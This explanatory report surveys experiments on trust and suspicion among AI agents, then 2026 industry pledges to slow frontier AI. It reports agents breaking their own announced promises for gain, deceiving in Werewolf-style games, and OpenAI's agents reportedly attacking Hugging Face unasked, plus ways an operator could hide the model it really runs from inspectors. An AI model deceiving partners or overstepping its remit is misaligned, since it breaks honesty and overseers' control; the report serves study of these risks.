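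Checking innocent members can be reasonable. When a volunteer dies, the survivors learn that some part of the password was wrong, but not which part. A coalition that discovers a leak without knowing its source is in the same position, and would be right to check everyone.

The timing of failures also mattered. The next table shows the share of the Claude models' checks that targeted D, excluding games in which D was wrong.

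| Games in which D was wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |

Two failures at the start drew far more lasting suspicion than two failures four games apart, even though the second of the separated failures was more recent. If D's failures are independent of one another, their spacing gives no information about D's reliability. Chen suggests that the agents carry their experience forward as a short story, and that two failures in a row fit the story "D is unreliable" better than two scattered ones.

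This effect is clearest when the failures come first. Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D when D failed in games 4 and 5 than when it failed in games 1 and 5, partly because the average includes three games before any failure. But in the last three games, too, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% after failures in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite and were more suspicious at the end if D had built up a good record before failing.

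### Dying of indecision

GPT-5.1, which checked least in the games with failures, had the highest score in all six scenarios. It averaged 3.8 of a possible 4 coins with a reliable teammate and 2.6 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last in every scenario, with scores between 0.7 and 1.2. In the scenarios with failures, its agents survived 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered, while 1% came from trusting a wrong answer. The other models' agents also died mostly because nobody volunteered, though the share was lower (68% for GPT-5.1).

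The rules explain much of this. Checking costs a coin and uses up the round, so an agent that checks can't volunteer in that round. Suppose an agent doubts only D's answer and nobody else is about to volunteer. If it volunteers at once, it keeps its four coins unless D is wrong. If it checks first, it has three coins left and a one-in-four chance of dying before it can use what it learned, so it can expect 2.25 coins on average. Checking is worthwhile only if D is wrong more than 44% of the time. Even in Chen's harshest scenario, D was wrong in 3 of 11 games, or 27%.

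Agents also have a reason to wait that is unrelated to distrust. A volunteer takes all the risk for no extra reward, so each agent would prefer that another one volunteer. Flash also scored badly when D was always right, so its losses are hard to attribute to a reaction to failure, and it may have been a weaker player.

No policy in the middle of the ranking was best in both cases. With a reliable teammate, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins, nearly matching GPT-5.1, but it fell to 1.92 after two early failures. Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

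Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. This conclusion applies where delay is dangerous, as in this game. In an agreed slowdown of AI development, the members have already chosen to wait, so time spent on checks would harm them much less.

### Checks that are not worth their price

Chu and Huang (2026) varied the costs in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. They tested seven models, most newer than Chen's, on 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about working with an imperfect partner. The rules give every cost and probability, so they could calculate the best choice at each step.

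In 74 scenarios, the model could buy a check before work began. Skipping the check was the better choice in 32 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, a check cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, and six of the seven models bought it. The models bought 108 needless checks in total, and 61 of these would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Models skipped worthwhile checks less often. Among the models for which Chu and Huang give figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so most often, skipping 8 of 42.

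The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios. So a language model can avoid needless checking, at least when the rules are fully spelled out.

Several models responded to evidence in the right direction but were too cautious to begin with. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and paid for a full guarantee after a failure.

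Models also missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended or rely on one adviser. Reserving both was slightly cheaper at first, but the agent would learn only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser let the agent learn whether that adviser was good, and reduced the expected cost over all three stages from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving 14 times. But it bought a formal audit in all seven matched scenarios where it could learn the same thing that way.

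Chu and Huang therefore argue that the number of checks alone is a poor measure of trust, which is a fair criticism of Chen's method. An agent may check often because it distrusts its partner or because it misjudges the value of a check. Better information about the partner didn't reliably help. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

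### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, also define trust as reduced monitoring, but they study it in a mathematical model of evolution. A population of 100 agents plays repeated two-player games that last 50 rounds on average. An agent has to pay to find out whether its partner cooperated, and each agent follows one of five strategies:

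| Strategy | What it does | When it pays to look |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | Never |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit for tat until its partner has cooperated three times more than it has defected, then simply cooperates | Every round at first, then a quarter of rounds |
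| Betrayer | Cooperates until its partner trusts it, then defects for good | Every round until then |

If a trusting cooperator catches its partner defecting, it goes back to tit for tat for the rest of the game. Agents tend to copy strategies that score better than their own, so successful strategies spread.

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding the trusting cooperator and the betrayer to the other three strategies increased cooperation at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues studied. Trusting cooperators became the most common type when the cost was moderate. Tit for tat did worse as monitoring became more expensive, and always defecting was the most common strategy at high costs.

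Two trusting cooperators score higher than two tit-for-tat players because they look less often. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round, and in the main examples each look subtracts 0.25 points. Over exactly 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each look 50 times and end with 37.5 points, while two trusting cooperators each look about 15 times and end with 46.3.

A betrayer exploits a trusting cooperator in about four rounds before the cooperator checks, compared with one round for tit for tat. If one partner in ten is a betrayer and the rest are honest, trusting still earns more on average unless each exploited round loses the cooperator more than about 27 points, or 27 times the value of a round of cooperation. For most everyday teamwork, constant checking would not be worthwhile. If a single round of cheating could decide a race to build advanced AI, the loss might well be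 above that level, and members would have reason to check every round.

In stag hunts, by contrast, trusting strategies were fairly common but did not increase cooperation. Tit for tat helped cooperation get started, and then agents that always cooperated could take over without paying to check their teammates.

This changed when agents sometimes defected by mistake. Tit for tat punishes a mistake, its partner punishes the punishment, and cooperation can break down for many rounds. A trusting cooperator often isn't checking when the mistake happens, so it doesn't retaliate. With error rates up to about 10%, trusting strategies increased cooperation in all three types of game that Perret and colleagues studied. Like the less sensitive monitor in the railway section, these strategies raise fewer false alarms. Checking in 4% of rounds instead of 25% increased cooperation further in stag hunts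 but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is more tempting.

In the model, an agent that loses trust never regains it, and the rule for when to trust is fixed in advance. Chen's agents, however, started to relax again after D had played well for several games. This might make real cooperation more durable, but it could also give a patient betrayer a second chance.

### Whether suspicion finds the right agent

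In the escape room, a check produced a fact about one puzzle, but members of a coalition often have only one another's words and behaviour to go on. Researchers study this situation with games such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers kill an honest player each night, and every day the group can vote to expel a suspect. The honest players win if they expel all the deceivers, and lose once the deceivers equal or outnumber them.

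In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played 100 games with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who could secretly learn one player's role each night, and a doctor who could protect someone. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. The rules favour the werewolves, but the villagers would have won about 23% of games if the group had expelled one player at random every day, even without a seer or doctor. The villagers' discussions and votes seem not to have helped them, although expelling a player required a majority, which made it harder.

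After each statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive. They missed 43% of the statements that the speakers had marked as deceptive and flagged 44% of the honest ones. (These rates come from the published counts, which do not match the paper's reported recall of 48%.) The players flagged 60% of the werewolves' statements, 62% of the seer's, 61% of the doctor's and 50% of the villagers'. The seer and the doctor had good reasons to keep quiet about what they knew, and their caution made them look deceptive. An AI developer with ordinary trade secrets could draw suspicion in the same way.

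Suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% during the game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%, so more conversation did help distinguish the two. But the evidence is limited, because the detailed counts by role cover only 324 statements, or about ten games at the paper's average of 32 statements per game.

Games with votes and irreversible attacks show more directly whom misplaced suspicion harms. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) reports a similar game with three traitors and seven faithful agents, all copies of one model, played ten times for each of three models. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf with a DeepSeek model. One honest player, the witch, could irreversibly poison another player. In some games, a separate program estimated each player's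 likely role from public events and gave the agents its estimates.

| Decision | Share aimed at an honest player |
|---|---|
| Votes by faithful agents, DeepSeek-V3 | 44% |
| Votes by faithful agents, GPT-4o-mini | 45% |
| Votes by faithful agents, GPT-4o | 90% |
| Poisonings by the witch, without the program | 76% (22 of 29) |
| Poisonings by the witch, with the program | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Random choice at the start of either game | 62% |

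The first two models did somewhat better than chance, but their results varied widely from game to game. GPT-4o's faithful agents did much worse than chance, and 93% of its traitors survived to the end, compared with 33% for the other two. Because GPT-4o played both sides, we can't tell from Curvo's results how much of this was due to its skill at deceiving and how much to its weakness at detecting deception. All three are older models.

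Without the program, the witch poisoned too few players to show that its choices were better than chance. With it, the witch poisoned less often and more accurately, and the honest side won 39% of games instead of 20.5%. Gao and colleagues treat the cause of the improvement as unresolved. Agents chose the program's main suspect only 21% of the time, and the honest side benefited more when only the werewolves saw the program's estimates than when only honest players did. The improvement may come as much from agents taking fewer irreversible actions as from more accurate suspicions.

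Agents identify hostile teammates more accurately when they have concrete evidence. In *SocialGrid* (2026), a game in which crewmates look for hidden impostors, 43% of the crewmates' votes were correct. Among the 13% of votes that cited something concrete, such as having witnessed a killing, 55% were correct. Most votes relied on superficial cues such as "erratic movement".

A hostile member can also direct suspicion at someone else. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,224 accusations and weaker expressions of suspicion from Werewolf games to 40 openly available models, each playing an honest observer. The models rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then reported how much the message had changed their assessments.

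A direct accusation moved a model's rating of the accused 0.98 points towards the wolf side if the accuser was a villager, and 0.74 points if the accuser was a wolf. It also made the accuser look more innocent. When a model already trusted the accuser, the accuser's true role made almost no difference, with shifts of 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did learn to disregard wolves they already distrusted. Yang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, and they showed each model its earlier rating, which may have influenced the second one.

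A patient traitor could therefore earn a group's trust and then use it to get an innocent member expelled. Baliga and Sjöström's extremist faces an audience that knows what he wants, whereas these models often believed an accuser because they were wrong about which side the accuser was on.

Telling agents that their teammates are innocent can backfire too. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), teams of agents voted on chess moves, and in some games an overseer told them how likely each teammate was to be an impostor. One agent was told that the probability was zero for all three of its teammates and concluded that it must be the impostor. It then abandoned the move it had recommended and voted for the worst one on offer. Another agent took a clean report to mean that its teammates were good at chess, and went along with their mediocre move.

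## Promises, reputation and readable code among AI agents

An agent that can't tell which of its teammates is hostile can ask them to promise good behaviour, check their past behaviour, or ask them to commit in a form it can inspect. Promises are the easiest to get, but language models often break them when they benefit from doing so.

### How often models keep their word

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games for three to five players. Each prompt listed the actions that the model and the other players had publicly announced, then asked the model to choose its actual action privately, with the instruction to maximize its payout. On average, models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

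These figures probably make the models look less trustworthy than they are. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same choices, which means the models hadn't chosen the promises they broke. Many of the broken promises also hurt nobody. In a game called Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If one player announced 5 and another announced 2, the first would earn −4 by keeping its word and 2 by cutting its effort to 2, at no loss to anyone else. Models took 73% of the chances to gain without harming the group and 38% of the chances to gain at its expense.

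Most of the departures from announcements that helped the player and hurt the group came in two games where any departure that helps the player hurts the group. In one of them, the public goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In a group of three, a player gets back only half a token for each one they put in. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their announcements 83% of the time in this game, as would be expected from a model that always gives nothing and so breaks five of the six possible announcements.

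Weakest Link is closer to a stag hunt, because everyone does best if all make full effort, but a player's effort is wasted if anyone else slacks. Six of the nine models never chose an effort level that would have lowered the group's effort below what the players had announced, although the announcements weren't binding. Non-binding messages can also help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, but they seem most useful when nobody has much reason to lie.

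In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The table shows how often agents in single-model groups acted against their announcements.

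| Game | The difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Players split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going to the bar pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catching too many fish destroys the lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must bear a cost or all lose | 29% | 62% | 66% |
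| Public Goods | Keeping tokens pays more than sharing them | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is wasted if anyone slacks | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest across the games. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time, although a written plan may not cause the choice.

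Honesty and cooperation did not always go together. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points a round, where a fully cooperating group earns 3. Claude agents at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. After the first round they mostly told the truth, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and earned 2 points a round. In the public goods game, by contrast, Claude's trust ratings, honesty and earnings all rose together.

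The Weakest Link results are the most relevant to suspicion. Claude agents kept every promise and earned the full 5 points in every round. GPT-5.2 agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round and only about 10% by the end, but their earnings stayed near 0.6 because they were now truthfully announcing very little effort. So a group can get stuck in the bad outcome of a stag hunt even when its members can talk and mostly tell the truth.

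Mixing models caused further trouble in the Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models treat them as non-binding. But Llama agents broke nearly all of their own announcements in this game, so a simpler explanation may be that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever anyone has said. The gap reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, with the Llama agents averaging 2.85 points more.

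Talking doesn't protect a group from a member determined to defect. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had groups of four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, and talk before each round. Groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents preserved the resource for all 12 rounds when everyone cooperated. When a script made one agent uncooperative, the resource lasted 5.2 rounds on average. In one scripted behaviour, called panic buying in the paper, the agent took too much early out of fear that others would do so first. This destroyed the fishery sooner than false promises did, but not as quickly as plain greed. Because the fear was scripted, the experiment doesn't show how often agents become frightened without a script.

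### When a good reputation is worth keeping

Reputation gives an agent a reason to keep its promises if future partners can find out when it breaks them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the payoffs are 5, 3 and 1. If nobody cooperates again with a player they know has cheated, cheating a cooperator gains the player 5 − 3 = 2 points in that round. But if the others notice, the player loses 3 − 1 = 2 points in every later round.

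Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. For example, a 90% chance of another round gives a w of 0.9. The future losses are worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w). If the others notice cheating with probability q, a player has no reason to cheat as long as the gain now is at most the detection chance times the future loss:

2 ≤ q × 2w/(1 − w)

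This simplifies to w ≥ 1/(1 + q). If the others always notice, q is 1 and cooperation holds when w is at least 0.5. If they notice a quarter of the time, w must be at least 0.8, and if they notice a tenth of the time, at least 0.91. The condition also covers a player that plans to cheat repeatedly, because it faces the same choice after each unnoticed round. The condition leaves out false alarms, which reduce the benefit of a good reputation, as in the railway cartel.

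The condition assumes that whoever cheats will still be around under the same name to face the consequences, which may not be true of AI agents.

If newcomers get full trust at once, a cheater can return under a new name and lose nothing. The others could protect themselves by refusing to cooperate with any newcomer for its first few rounds. With w at 0.9, a renamed cheater would lose 1.8 points from one round of refusal, which is less than the 2 it gained by cheating, so the others would need two rounds. But every honest newcomer would face the same refusals and lose 3.8 of the 30 points it could otherwise expect.

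**Copying.** An operator that runs a hundred copies of an agent under separate names can let one of them cheat and lose only that copy's future. If the operator was going to delete the copy after the task, there is no future to lose, and w is zero. Putting all the copies under one name would be a much stronger deterrent to cheating, because all of them would suffer for it, but a false accusation against one copy would also hurt them all.

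After a developer retrains a model, the model's record describes an earlier version. Suppose that in each round there is a 20% chance that the others will disregard the agent's past because of retraining. If w is 0.9, future punishment then deters cheating only as much as it would if w were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When the others notice a quarter of the cheating, w must be at least 0.8 to deter it, so the agent gains by cheating. Retraining also makes a good record less useful to partners, since the new version may behave worse than the old one.

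### Programs that read each other

An agent could instead show the others the rule it will follow. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. According to the summary in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), such programs can support the same outcomes as a repeated game, namely those that give every player at least what it could guarantee itself. Agents that read each other's code can therefore cooperate in a single round, without first building reputations.

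The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in papers as early as 1984. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither wants to change. But readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because any stable pair of actions in the original game remains stable when players submit programs (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

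Requiring identical code is also fragile. Two developers who each wrote a cooperative program would almost certainly write it differently, and even an extra space would make both programs defect. Later researchers therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program does.

One approach uses proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots that search long enough will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. This conditional statement is itself provable, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that its conclusion is then provable too, so there is a proof for both programs to find.

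Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. The program in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and the rest copy it. With a 5% chance of cooperating outright, this takes 19 simulations on average. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5% of the time, so the defector earns 1.2 points on average, while a program that cooperates earns 3.

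Larger coalitions are harder to handle this way. If every program simulates two others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows instead of dying out.

Reading code has also proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read one another's code. Analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that read and adapted to their opponents' code, and a population of them settled close to a program equilibrium. But a program that a model writes is much easier to read than the model itself.

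### Removing fear from a stag hunt

With two players, the stag hunt of El Mir and colleagues has a trust threshold of 0.30. If each player submits a program, one option is the conditional program "hunt the stag if the other program is identical to this one, and hunt hare otherwise". The table shows what a player earns with each choice.

| Its own program | The other always hunts stag | The other always hunts hare | The other is conditional |
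|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunts stag | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always hunts hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The conditional program never earns less than hunting hare, whatever the other player submits, so a player can submit it safely even when almost certain that the other is hostile. The trust threshold is therefore zero, and a rumour about the other player gives no reason to withdraw.

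All of this depends on each program running as shown. Suppose the other player displays the conditional program, but there is a chance x that it will actually run one that hunts hare. A player who relies on the display will earn 10 × (1 − x) on average, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if x is at most 0.7, which means there must be at least a 30% chance that the displayed program is the real one. This is the same trust threshold as before, except that the player now has to trust the display instead of the other player's intentions.

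In a stag hunt, an honest display is in everyone's interest, because a player who secretly hunts hare gets 3 instead of 10. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who displays a cooperative program but runs one that defects gets 5 instead of 3, so a display that nobody can check is no better than a promise.

Language models make checking harder still. An operator could show the others one model and run another, add hidden instructions, or replace the model after the inspection. Even if the operator shows the real model, reading its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) doesn't reveal what it will do in the way that reading a short program does. One solution is to have someone else run the rules. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes an "oracle" that has no strategy of its own and carries out the conditional clauses that the players have written. Players who trust the oracle's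 operator can then expect the clauses they are shown to be the ones that run.

### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four arrangements that could support cooperation among AI agents. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, and told each to maximize its own points. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about entrusting money to a partner, and one in which sellers undercut each other's prices. Every combination of models played three times under each of these arrangements, except for reputation, where partners had to change from round to round:

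- **Repetition.** Agents played the same partners again and could see the last three rounds. The prompt gave an 80% chance of another round.
- **Reputation.** Agents met new partners in each round and could see how those partners had recently behaved. In one version they could also see how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules were public.
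- **Contracts.** Agents could agree on payments between them that depended on what each one did.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a set of rules, and the group voted on which to use. The prisoner's dilemma gave an agent 3 points for cheating a cooperator, 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for being cheated. A good mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it and defects for the delegating agent if only one does, so delegating never scores less than defecting oneself. The mediator works like the conditional program, except that neither agent runs it. A good contract might require a defector to transfer 2 points to a partner that cooperated. A cheater would then end up with 1 point and its victim with 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the partner did.

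In the table, 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps. The last column is for a separate stag hunt, in which the payoff for joint cooperation is 5.

| Arrangement | Average in the four dilemmas | After higher-scoring models spread | Average points in the stag hunt |
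|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested | 4.96 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

Without any arrangement, nearly all the models defected. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain full cooperation among rational players, but universal defection is also stable under all of them. So the differences in the table come from how the models behaved. Mediation fell short mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognized the best action but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

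Contracts produced the most cooperation, but the agents did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The experiment enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rules perfectly, so the agents had no reason to doubt the enforcer. In a real coalition, members would have to trust whoever collected the payments and judged who had cooperated.

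Reputation did much worse than repetition in the four dilemmas, even though the records were accurate. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in their written reasoning 58% of the time, more than under any other arrangement. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time.

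Such retaliation can spread distrust to innocent agents. If B defects against A because A is a known cheater, C may see only that B defected, and refuse to cooperate with B. Giving the models records of earlier partners lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though these records should solve the problem by letting C see that A deserved it. The models may have had trouble using so much information.

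The models also didn't respond to the prospect of future rounds as the condition for reputation predicts. Raising the chance of another round of the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90% should have made cheating less attractive, but under the simpler version of reputation, average earnings fell from 1.54 points to 1.32. The samples are small, but the results suggest that calculating the right incentives is not enough to predict what current models will do.

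The ranking reversed in the stag hunt. Reputation came first, with nearly full cooperation, and contracts came last, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only about 3.5 points under them. An agent in the dilemmas needs something that changes its payoffs, but in a stag hunt it only needs reassurance that the others will cooperate, which a partner's record seems to provide. If fear is all that threatens a coalition, sharing reliable records may help as much as binding contracts and be easier to arrange.

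## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI development

Tewolde and colleagues' agents had accurate records of their partners' past behavior, but the companies that promised to slow frontier AI in 2026 could judge one another by little more than product releases and public statements. The companies use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, by agreement or alone. By early December several companies had made promises about pacing, but they had not agreed on any limit that one of them could break.

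### From a conditional pause to a call for pacing

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If every company followed such a rule, none would stop in a close race because none would be far enough ahead. If one company did pull ahead, it would stop alone until the others had nearly caught up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rule may therefore seldom produce a pause. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic was following it, since a company's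 lead depends partly on models it has not released.

Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer critical of the company recalls dismissing the offer in June on the grounds that some rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to honour it. The offer resembles the conditional program in the previous section, but companies can't inspect one another as those programs could. Each could therefore make the offer sincerely and still wait for the others to go first.

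In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

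In a stag hunt, a player who wants to cooperate may still hold back if it thinks the others don't know it wants to, so common knowledge matters. The letter showed each company that senior researchers at its rivals shared its worry. But the signatories spoke for themselves, not their companies, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. The letter was cheap talk, meaning it bound no one, but cheap talk can help when the main obstacle is doubt about what others want.

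On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent the time on safety. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators.

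Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman's reply nor Musk's was a full endorsement of the plan.

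Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, pacing would make releases a worse guide to what companies are doing, because a company that had stopped training and one that was training in secret would both stop releasing new capabilities, and their rivals could not tell them apart.

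### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's report on the signing (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable, so a signatory that breaks it faces no penalty except embarrassment.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

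| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from reaching other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

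None of the four commitments limits how fast a company can train its next model. They do give the companies a first, easy chance to show that they keep promises. Rivals can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but not whether the auditor is any good. A hostile company would probably keep these small promises too.

The lack of a penalty will matter more if the companies later add limits on training, because even a good monitor won't deter violations if flagged companies face no consequences. Customers, employees and investors might punish a company that broke the accord, but they would first have to find out.

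### Evaluators inside a company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. They are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They can check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

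On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had begun work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that the team has six members, who get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

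METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. The evaluators therefore answer more to the public than to a government, and they don't report to Anthropic's competitors. The comparison with banking fails here because METR can only publish, whereas a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct.

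AI developers can learn about their rivals' progress from METR's published reports. In the autumn, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. OpenAI could read that without learning how Anthropic trains its models. Under an agreement that limited the rate of progress, a developer would find it hard to explain away a doubling. But such a rough estimate would probably miss a head start of a few weeks.

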